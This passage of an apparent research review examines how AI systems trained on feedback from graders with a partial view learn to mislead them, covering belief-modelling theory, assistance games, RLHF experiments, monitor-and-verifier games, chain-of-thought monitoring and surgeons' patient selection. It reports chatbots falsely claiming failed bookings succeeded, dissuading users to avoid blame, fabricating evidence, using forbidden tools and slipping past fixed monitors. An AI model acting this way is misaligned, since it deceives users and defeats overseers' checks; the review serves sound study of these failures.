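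$$\lVert \tilde{G} - G \rVert \le \rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q$$

where $Q$ depends only on $\mathbf{B}$ and on which returns are possible. Halving the limit on the error in the beliefs therefore halves the limit on the error in the returns. This also limits the agent's *regret*, the value it loses relative to the best policy.

The guarantee is weak when $Q$ is large, which happens when $\mathbf{B}$ is close to being ambiguous. For example, suppose two outcomes have returns of 4 and 0, and the grader sees one of two blurry pictures. After one picture, the grader thinks the outcomes are equally likely, and after the other, they give the first outcome a 52 per cent chance. They therefore value the pictures at 2 and 2.08. If the designer believes the grader's second probability is 51 per cent, the only returns that fit are 6 and −2. An error of one percentage point has doubled the inferred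 difference between the outcomes, because the designer had to infer it from a difference of only two percentage points in the grader's beliefs.

### Beliefs about features

Real graders think about a few aspects of a run, not its whole history, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with *features*, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability. The true return of a program is the sum of the grader's rewards for the features it has. The grader's score is the same sum over the features they believe it has. If the designer knows both lists of features, they can work out the rewards from the grader's scores and then apply them to the real features. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that graders give numerical scores instead of comparing pairs.

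Suppose a valid program is worth 3 points and a vulnerability subtracts 5 points. The grader gives 3 points to both a clean program and a vulnerable one because they miss the vulnerability. If they never notice a vulnerability in any program, their scores contain no information about how much they would mind one, and the learned return function might even reward vulnerabilities. But suppose the grader notices the vulnerability in another program and scores it −2. Comparing that score with the clean program's shows that a vulnerability subtracts 5 points, so the designer can correct the first vulnerable program's score from 3 to −2. This works as long as the grader notices some vulnerabilities.

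Lang and Forré call a model of the grader *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. According to their Theorem 2.11, a model is complete if the real feature list of every possible run is a weighted sum of believed feature lists. In the example, the real features of the program whose vulnerability the grader missed match the believed features of the program whose vulnerability the grader noticed.

Assumptions about what the grader values can make up for missing observations. In a simplified version of the robot-hand example, a hand and a button each occupy a cell of a two-by-two grid. The grader looks at the grid from below and cannot tell an arrangement from its mirror image with top and bottom swapped. The designer knows that only pressing can earn a reward, but that knowledge still allows a bonus for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty in its mirror image, which cancel out in the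 grader's scores. If the designer also assumes that the grader doesn't care about the scene's orientation, the ambiguity disappears.

All of this assumes that the designer knows which features a program really has and which ones the grader noticed, which comes close to assuming that the problem is solved. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement to a model that *covers* the true one. A model does this if, for any rewards the grader might attach to their own features, some rewards for the model's features reproduce both the true returns of all runs and the grader's scores for all observations. They prove in Theorem 3.2 that a covering model that is also complete recovers the true return, even if the designer never learns the grader's features. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so making it more flexible may leave it incomplete.

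They propose building such a model from the internal activations of a large pretrained AI model, because earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in these activations. The designer would first give the AI model what the grader saw and fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to the grader's scores. The designer would then give the AI model the whole run and score it with the same probe. For the software installer, the probe might learn from logs to score failed installations low. If the activations represent failure in the same way when the AI model reads the full run, the probe would also penalise a failure missing from the log.

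The AI model first has to interpret the observation as the grader does. If the grader only lacks information, giving the model the same log may be enough. This is almost the same as standard RLHF, except that the reward model receives only what the grader saw while it learns from their feedback. If the grader also lacks ability, the AI model has to have the same limitations. Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning it to think like a human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint.

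They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing its activations in the same way, and an early version might miss different things than a person would. The probe can also detect a run's flaws only if the full model represents them. Fitting the probe to comparisons instead of scores would lose the theoretical guarantee, because comparisons leave a constant undetermined, which could distort the returns the probe gives to whole runs.

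### When hiding information helps the person

Hiding information can also help a person, as when the assistant in the earlier example removes a scam from search results because it cannot send a warning. Emmons and colleagues study such cases as *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff but only the person knows their own preferences. They define interfering with observations as choosing the less informative of two otherwise equivalent actions, and ask when the best assistant has to do this.

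An assistant that shares the person's goals often has good reason to reveal its failures. In one example, logging is switched off and CUDA installs half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person should skip it and get 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the person can run the experiment only after a success, which gains half a point on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, because its payoff depends on what the person does next rather than on how good the log looks.

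Theorem 4.2 generalises this by showing that if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which it never interferes. Interference can help when the assistant has private information. Suppose three versions of CUDA are available and only the assistant knows which one works with the person's other software. Choosing from the full list, the person has a one in three chance of picking the right version. If the assistant removes the other two, the person is certain to pick the right one. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of strategies requires interference of this kind.

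The incentive to interfere disappears if the assistant can tell the person which version to install. Theorem 4.5 proves this for messages that carry no penalty for sending, have no length limit and are perfectly understood. Real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant even for assistants that can send text.

Whether a shortened list hides anything also depends on what the person knows about the assistant. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. When Emmons and colleagues apply their definition to the assistant's whole strategy instead of to single actions, they find that every game has an optimal pair of strategies without interference (Theorem 4.7).

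Interfering to learn someone's preferences is harder to defend. In the paper's example, a person chooses between two computers on a cluster. They care a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both computers are optimised for ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one appear to be optimised for graphics. It then uses the person's choice to guide later decisions it makes for them. The assistant is giving the person false information, not just leaving something out. It could ask instead, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant with so many decisions to make that asking every time would be a burden.

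The trick is useful only because the person picks whichever computer they like better. They could use their choice as a code, such as picking the first computer to show that they prefer graphics processors, but both sides would have to agree on the code beforehand. Letting the assistant send messages does not remove the incentive to interfere, because the person has the information that the assistant lacks. If both can send messages, Theorem 5.3 guarantees an optimal pair of strategies in which the person chooses naturally and the assistant does not interfere.

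Human error creates an incentive to withhold information even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two options for a command, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better, and that option is worth 4 on average. Assume the person follows the Boltzmann formula, scaled so that a one-point lead gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing correctly. With the summary, they choose correctly 98 per cent of the time and average 3.93 points. With the manual, they almost always choose correctly when the better option is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, so they average 3.86.

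Emmons and colleagues prove that for any level of human rationality short of perfect, some game has this property. The gain in the example is under 2 per cent, though, and it depends on the formula's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The calculation leaves out the length of the manual, which may be the better practical reason for offering a summary.

In another simulation, a person chose among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. The person saw one attribute of every product, while the assistant saw the other attribute of some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant saw no attributes, hiding products only lowered the average payoff. As it saw more, the best number of products to hide increased, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the person knew about it. If the person chose almost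 at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself, even when it had information about only two.

Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants that disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. If the disclosure includes the rule the assistant follows, the user can also work out why an item is missing from the list.

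## What models learn from graders with a partial view, in experiments

Lang and colleagues' simulations do not show what a language model learns from ordinary feedback. Other experiments have trained language models on scores that imitate human judgement and compared the results with a record of the truth that the graders did not have. Some graders lacked facts, while others had the facts but too little time or skill to use them.

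### Convincing answers under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF improves a model's answers or only makes them more convincing. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

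The graders were 35 experienced readers and 10 computing or engineering students who knew Python. The readers were limited mainly by time. They had the passage in front of them but only three minutes per answer, and reading the passage alone would take about fifteen minutes at 250 words a minute. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. They were also short of time, but judging an algorithm takes ability as well, and they did not have the benchmark's tests.

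Automatic rewards stood in for these graders during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on other people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other, more general model on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they first studied how people check programs and found that people wrote only about 2.4 simple tests each time, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward matched people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as people matched one another (0.63).

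The graders then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

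The share of correct answers barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both times. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the readers in the first column ended up worse than chance.

Carelessness does not explain this, because the programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a grader wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests but every test the grader tried. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more believable.

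Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the reward was at fault.

### The dispute over these results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the models in this experiment had little chance to learn anything else. For example, the code truncated about 35 per cent of the programming prompts, which contained the problem and its tests. A model can't learn to solve a problem when it sees only part of it, but it can still learn to write something that looks like a solution. In such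 cases the model had less information than the grader, whereas the experiment was meant to study the reverse.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. When they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and made the setup slightly more realistic, the model stopped exploiting the reward but still learned little useful. When they also fixed two bugs, the result reversed, and RLHF appeared to improve the model's accuracy greatly.

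The middle column of the table is therefore poor evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead. The other two columns are in doubt, but nobody in this exchange has refuted them. Chandna and colleagues say only that the flaws could plausibly explain part of those results, including the dense programs that fooled people. Wen and colleagues' models improved when rewarded for actual correctness, so the models could learn the tasks at least partly. The safest reading is that a model may learn to persuade when it cannot easily learn to be right. This doesn't establish how often a capable model would do so in a sound training setup.

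The evidence on that question from newer models is only indirect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) looked for "faking", in which a model answers a harmful request with something that sounds dangerous but does not work. Across six public models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, faking was slightly rarer after preference training than after training on example answers alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and fooling someone who wants a harmful answer differs from fooling a rater.

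*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still have problems with length, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and overconfidence. Policies trained on these models can still score higher by looking good, whether or not they learn to do so.

### Users who cannot see the booking fail

Carroll had earlier co-led an experiment much closer to the software installer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from its users. In one of their four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees the chatbot's messages but not its tool use, and tends to give a thumbs-down when told about the error.

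The chatbot learned three ways to avoid this. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

The other three settings involved different weaknesses, since users could see everything the chatbot wrote. They asked for support with a harmful habit, agreement with their politics, or advice on whether to try something risky such as smoking. In the first two settings, users rewarded agreement, which is closer to a failure of judgement than a lack of facts. In the third, the risky choice felt good at first, and users gave feedback before any harm appeared.

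Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and about 128,000 opening prompts, 12,800 of them about bookings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with only 2 per cent of users responding that way. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Training rewards a higher average rating, and if the chatbot can recognise the vulnerable users from their messages, treating them differently raises their ratings without lowering those from the other 98 per cent. Paid raters are safer from this kind of targeting, because a model usually has no information about who will grade it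 and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes made it harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot talked users out of booking instead. It could do this by asking about the weather, which gave the filter no false statement to detect.

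All the users in these experiments were simulated. Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied most of the feedback, and GPT-4o-mini supplied it for the advice on risky choices. The booking result depends on how strongly the simulated users disliked hearing about errors. It does not depend on a gullible minority, since no user sees the tool. Real customers might react harshly to a false confirmation once they reached the airport, but they would already have given their thumbs-up by then.

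### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

One remedy is to delay the rating until the user knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. A shopper needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, while the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper learns some of this information only after the purchase.

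Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the shopper and the rater. When it rated conversations immediately, training raised satisfaction steadily while true utility fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one example, no television had 8K resolution, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did.

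The difference between the two kinds of rating can be written in terms of beliefs. Let $z$ be the impression that the conversation leaves on the rater, and let $U(s)$ be how well the shopper's decision turns out if the facts are $s$. An immediate rating reflects

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is the rater's belief about the facts. The chatbot can raise this value by making $b$ more optimistic. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the purchase with a *world model*, a model that predicts what happens next, and show the rater the outcome. The value becomes

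$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U(s)]$$

where $P^W$ is the world model's distribution over the facts. If the world model does not receive the conversation, nothing the chatbot says can change $P^W$. The chatbot can still affect the result by changing what the shopper decides to buy, which is what good advice is supposed to do.

Honesty can still score higher than lying when the simulation is wrong fairly often. Suppose no television is suitable, but the world model wrongly reports success in a share $q$ of purchases. If a reported success counts as 1 and a reported failure as −1, lying scores $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average. Telling the truth leads to no purchase and scores 0, which is higher whenever $q$ is below one half. This assumes the errors are random. If the world model always overrates one brand, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand.

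With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and true utility both rose during training. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, each of whom got prewritten replies from one version. People decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

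| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' scores in the first column are nearly equal, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

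The differences in the other columns are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios, so its results are better evidence of how people reacted to those ten than of how they shop in general. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot talked users out of booking, the second rating would not have shown it, because delayed feedback only shows the outcome of the choice a person made.

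Other measurements suggest that immediate feedback affects more than outright false claims. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of top ratings to more than 80 per cent. On the paper's marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements).

### Rewarding a monitor for finding deception

Instead of waiting for the outcome, a developer can have another model search the record of what the agent did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a grader that sees only part of the run, typically the final output, and adds two models. A *monitor* reads the whole run and reports either a specific deception by the agent or that it found none. A *verifier* then checks the monitor's report against the run. This resembles debate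 training, except that the agent never replies to the monitor.

The monitor's reward is the verifier's score $V$, which is $+c$ for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no deception, and $-c$ for a false or missed accusation. The agent receives the grader's score minus $\lambda V$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At equilibrium, the monitor gives the highest-scoring report on every possible run, including runs that never occur, and the agent chooses its best policy knowing this. A finite game always has such an equilibrium, because one can first find the best report for each run and then the agent's best policy given those reports.

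An honest equilibrium requires a large enough penalty. Write $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ for the amount by which the grader overestimates policy $\pi$ on average, and let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is both honest and truly best. If the verifier is perfect and every dishonest policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max_k V\big] > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*)$$

where $k$ ranges over the possible reports, then the agent and the monitor are both honest at every equilibrium. The left side is the average penalty under the best possible monitor. The right side is how much more the grader's errors favour the dishonest policy than the honest one.

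In the installation example with a 50 per cent chance of success and a trusting grader, the grader overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1 point and that of open installation by 0. If only hidden failures count as deception, hiding errors is penalized in half the runs, so the average penalty is $\lambda c/2$ and the condition requires $\lambda c > 2$. Any $\lambda c$ above 1 would be enough, since hiding errors appears to be worth 1.5 points and open installation 1. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the half point of real value lost by hiding errors.

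An honest agent may still not choose the best policy, however. If the installation works one time in five and $\lambda c$ is 4, which satisfies the condition, hiding errors now earns $0 - 0.8 \times 4 = -3.2$. Skipping the installation still earns −1, because the grader suspects a hidden failure, and installing openly earns −0.8. Neither is deceptive, so neither incurs a penalty, and the agent installs openly even though skipping would be better for the user. Of the two failures in Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5, the penalty removes deceptive inflation but leaves overjustification. A monitor might fix this if it could also earn the agent credit by reporting that the agent was right to skip the step, but in Li and colleagues' game a report of no deception has no effect.

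### How many mistakes the verifier can make

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the verifier's average score and the correct score for any report on any run. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor remains honest if $\varepsilon < c/2$.

When a run is deceptive, a correct accusation earns $c$ and any other report earns $-c$, a difference of $2c$. When a run is honest, a correct report earns 0 and a false accusation earns $-c$, a difference of $c$. If the verifier scores the right report $\varepsilon$ too low and the wrong one $\varepsilon$ too high, the smaller difference shrinks to $c - 2\varepsilon$. The monitor still earns the most by telling the truth as long as $c > 2\varepsilon$. The agent's penalty must also outweigh its advantage after allowing for verifier error.

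To reduce errors, Li and colleagues require the monitor to support each accusation by quoting the agent's behaviour and the evidence against it, and explaining how they connect. A simple text search rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in the record. A fixed language model, usually Qwen3-8B, then judges whether the quotations support the accusation. If an accusation fails these checks, the monitor loses points and the agent doesn't.

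They estimate $\varepsilon/c$ at 0.176 with Qwen3-8B as the verifier, 0.399 with Qwen3-4B and 0.485 with Gemma-3-4B. All three are below the limit of 0.5, the last only just. When they removed the text search, the verifier approved about half of the false reports, the estimate rose to 1.013 and the agent broke the rules almost every time. The same happened when they had the verifier score without reasoning first.

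But the theorem concerns the worst case, and these estimates are averages. Each is twice the larger of two error rates, the rate at which the verifier rejects valid reports and the rate at which it approves invalid ones. The Gemma verifier rejected 24.27 per cent of valid reports, which gives 0.485. If those rejections are random, the average is a fair guide. If the verifier always rejects accusations about one particular trick, then $\varepsilon$ is $2c$ for that trick, four times the limit, and the agent can use the trick freely. The estimates don't distinguish between these cases, so they don't establish that the theorem applies.

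### Results on three tasks

Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the role-playing task, the agent plays a professional who has a hidden motive or made a mistake that only the agent knows about, and a user asks about it. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions and has access to a forbidden tool that supplies the correct answers. In WebShop, it shops from a catalogue of 1.18 million products and has access to two forbidden tools that make the job easier. The graders were able to judge what the agent had done but lacked information about it.

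The table compares agents trained only for task reward with agents also trained with a monitor. The monitor either stayed fixed or kept learning during training. A success counts only if the agent didn't use a forbidden tool.

| Agent | Training | Deceptive replies, role-playing | Forbidden tool use, SearchQA | Success, SearchQA | Success, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Task reward only | 93.4% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
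| Gemma-3-4B | Fixed monitor | 60.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Learning monitor | 6.3% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Task reward only | 76.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed monitor | 22.4% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Learning monitor | 9.4% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Task reward only | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed monitor | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
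| Qwen3-8B | Learning monitor | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

The learning monitor did best in every column for every agent. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed monitors to the agent trying many phrasings during training, with the reward making any phrasing that gets past the monitor more common. A monitor that keeps learning can adapt to the new phrasing.

Some of Li and colleagues' summary claims are too strong. They report that training for task reward drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in every task, but in role-playing Qwen3-8B's deception rate fell from 69.0 to 30.9 per cent. They also report that their method beat the best alternative in WebShop by an average of 39.8 points, but the advantage was 50 points or more for the two smaller agents and only 5.4 for Qwen3-8B. Three small models are weak evidence of a trend, but larger agents may not need a learning monitor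 as much.

Using a forbidden tool is also not quite the same as deception. After training on task reward alone, Qwen3-8B used the forbidden tool for almost every SearchQA question, but it presented the result as an ordinary web search only 5.2 per cent of the time. The grader's limited view mostly let the agent break a rule without penalty, and the agent rarely had to hide anything. In role-playing, where deception has its usual meaning, another model (GPT-5.6 Sol) judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 93.3 per cent of 480 samples.

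Qwen3-8B did about equally well with a smaller monitor, Qwen2.5-3B. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models can oversee stronger ones. But the verifier, which decided whether each accusation was valid, was still Qwen3-8B and so was as capable as the agent.

### Leaving the reasoning out of the score

Developers have a reason to withhold a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, even though these results might suggest that a grader should see as much as possible. A model that loses points for bad reasoning may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Monitors can read the chain of thought for signs that the model plans to do something wrong. OpenAI relies on such monitors and says in an announcement, which appears in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, that it avoids penalising misaligned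 reasoning during reinforcement learning so that they remain useful.

This restricts only the training score. A training grader can judge the agent's actions and output while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and alerts people to problems without affecting the reward. In Li and colleagues' game, by contrast, everything the monitor finds can become a penalty. Such penalties are less of a concern when the evidence is the agent's use of a tool, because the agent can avoid them only by not using the tool or by evading the monitor. Applying the same penalty to written reasoning would create the pressure that OpenAI wants to avoid.

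The restriction is easy to break by mistake. OpenAI found that automated graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of models it later released. It corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis. OpenAI also publishes measurements of how well monitors can use its models' reasoning, including results for o3 and several GPT-5 models. These measurements should make a gradual decline in monitorability easier to notice.

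Hiding a model's reasoning from graders protects that reasoning only while the model keeps writing it out. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

Unscored reasoning can also be dishonest. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots without written reasoning, then asked one to reason before it replied. When it encouraged a harmful habit, it almost always justified this as being for the user's own well-being, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, so a monitor looking for an openly stated bad motive would rarely have found one.

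## Scores that average only over treated cases

A grader who sees everything about the scored cases can still draw the wrong conclusion if the system chooses the cases. The regulator may count every death correctly, but the surgeon can raise the published survival rate either by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. Turning patients away is often easier, and it raises the rate even if they are the patients surgery would have helped most.

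### Report cards for heart surgeons

Bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries, is a well-known example. In December 1990, New York began publishing the mortality rate among each hospital's bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied what happened next, including to patients who never had the operation.

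They used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in New York and Pennsylvania after publication with the change in all other states over the same period. This removes the effects of nationwide trends and of lasting differences between states, but it assumes that nothing else changed cardiac care in those two states at the same time. As a check, they repeated the analysis using only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison.

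They also followed two groups of patients. One was the 967,882 people who had bypass surgery, a group that surgeons could shape by turning people away. The other was about 1.77 million people admitted with a heart attack, about 13 per cent of whom had a bypass within a year. Hospitals have little control over who is in this group, because a heart attack is an emergency. Dranove and colleagues measured how ill people had been beforehand mainly by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

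Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7.0 per cent among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania. It fell by 1.6 per cent in the three neighbouring states and barely changed in the rest of the country. Among heart attack patients it rose by 8 to 9 per cent everywhere. Surgeons in the two states were therefore operating on healthier people, although the people who might need an operation had not become healthier.

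The table gives the estimated effect of the report cards in percentage points. "Sicker" patients had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Each cell has two estimates because the cards may have begun to affect New York in 1991 or only in 1993, after surgeons' names appeared.

| Patients | Readmitted with heart failure | Readmitted with a heart attack | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
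| Heart attack, healthier | −0.20, −0.18 | −0.15, −0.11 | +0.37, +0.13 |
| Heart attack, sicker | +2.07, +2.12 | +0.40, +0.41 | +0.35, +0.82 |
| All bypass patients | +0.14, +0.31 | −0.10, −0.17 | −1.17, −1.02 |

(For readmissions among sicker patients, the paper's text quotes 2.3 and 0.5 points, which are the differences from healthier patients. The figures here are the full effects.)

The death rate among bypass patients fell by about one point. Earlier studies of New York followed only those patients and concluded that care had improved, and Dranove and colleagues got roughly the same result when they left everyone else out. Healthier heart attack patients had more bypasses and did slightly better on readmissions. But sicker heart attack patients had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, which widen the artery from inside, and they were readmitted with heart failure considerably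 more often.

The heart failure result is the most robust. It shrinks from 2.1 points to about 1.5 when the comparison includes only the three neighbouring states, and to about 1.6 when the analysis allows New York and Pennsylvania their own trend. It remains statistically significant in both cases. The rise in deaths among sicker patients is significant with only one of the two starting dates. Hospital spending rose by about 4 per cent, but the increase is not significant in the comparison with neighbouring states.

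The cards also did some good. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, as one would expect if people used the cards to find better care. Surveys of doctors and patients conflict. In one, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, but other surveys found little effect on decisions.

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post about a later study by Chen and Meinecke, notes that once report cards are public, surgeons choose patients while patients choose surgeons, and the two effects are hard to separate. This matters most for comparisons between hospitals. Statewide results are less affected, because a patient who moves from one New York hospital to another does not change the average health of the state's bypass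 patients. The post also reports that both studies found better quality under public reporting, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the lower mortality among bypass patients to selection.

Dranove and colleagues note that their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards, and that surgeons may improve or leave the field over a longer period. They also blame the design of the cards, which covered everyone who had a procedure instead of everyone who had an illness. In California and Wisconsin, which reported deaths by illness, they found no robust change in who had surgery, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 points. This only weakly supports reporting by illness, because hospitals may have paid little attention to those cards, which used routine discharge records that the federal government had already been publishing in a similar form.

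### What each average rewards

Wang and colleagues use the New York and Pennsylvania cards as their main example of a score that averages outcomes over treated patients. The cards fit this description only loosely, because both states adjusted the published rates for patients' recorded health. The paper's model leaves out that adjustment, which makes the incentive easier to see.

Let $T_i$ be 1 if the surgeon operates on patient $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the patient's outcome. The *average treated outcome* is

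$$\text{ATO} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i T_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

and a surgeon who operates on nobody scores 0. Patients differ in some characteristic $x$, such as the severity of their disease. Write $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ for the average outcomes of patients of type $x$ with and without surgery, and $\tau(x) = \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)$ for the effect of surgery on them. The surgeon knows these averages, cares only about the score and operates on a share $\pi(x)$ of each type. If type $x$ makes up a share $P(x)$ of all patients, the expected score is

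$$\sum_x \mu_1(x)\, \frac{\pi(x)P(x)}{\sum_z \pi(z)P(z)}$$

The fraction is the share of the surgeon's caseload that belongs to type $x$. These shares add up to one, so the score is a weighted average of the values of $\mu_1$ and cannot exceed the largest of them. Ignoring the small chance that no such patient turns up, the surgeon reaches that maximum by operating only on the type with the highest $\mu_1(x)$, provided that value is above zero. The untreated outcome $\mu_0$ does not appear in the expression, so the surgeon has no reason to consider it.

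According to Proposition 1, the regret from this score, the average welfare per patient lost relative to the best policy, can be as large as you like if untreated outcomes have no limit. The proof uses two types. With surgery, the first has an outcome of 1 and the second an outcome of 0, so the surgeon operates only on the first, who make up a share $p$ of patients. The loss can then arise in two ways:

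- Without surgery, the first type would have had 0 and the second some negative value $\alpha$. Surgery would have helped the second type by $-\alpha$, so the regret is $-\alpha(1-p)$, which grows as $\alpha$ falls.
- Without surgery, the second type would have had −1 and the first some value $\beta$ above 1. The surgeon now harms every patient treated and withholds a benefit from the others, so the regret is $(1-p) + p(\beta - 1)$.

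The published proof has a minus sign between the last two terms, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. When the outcome is survival, the regret cannot exceed one life per patient, so it can be "as large as you like" only for outcomes on an open-ended scale.

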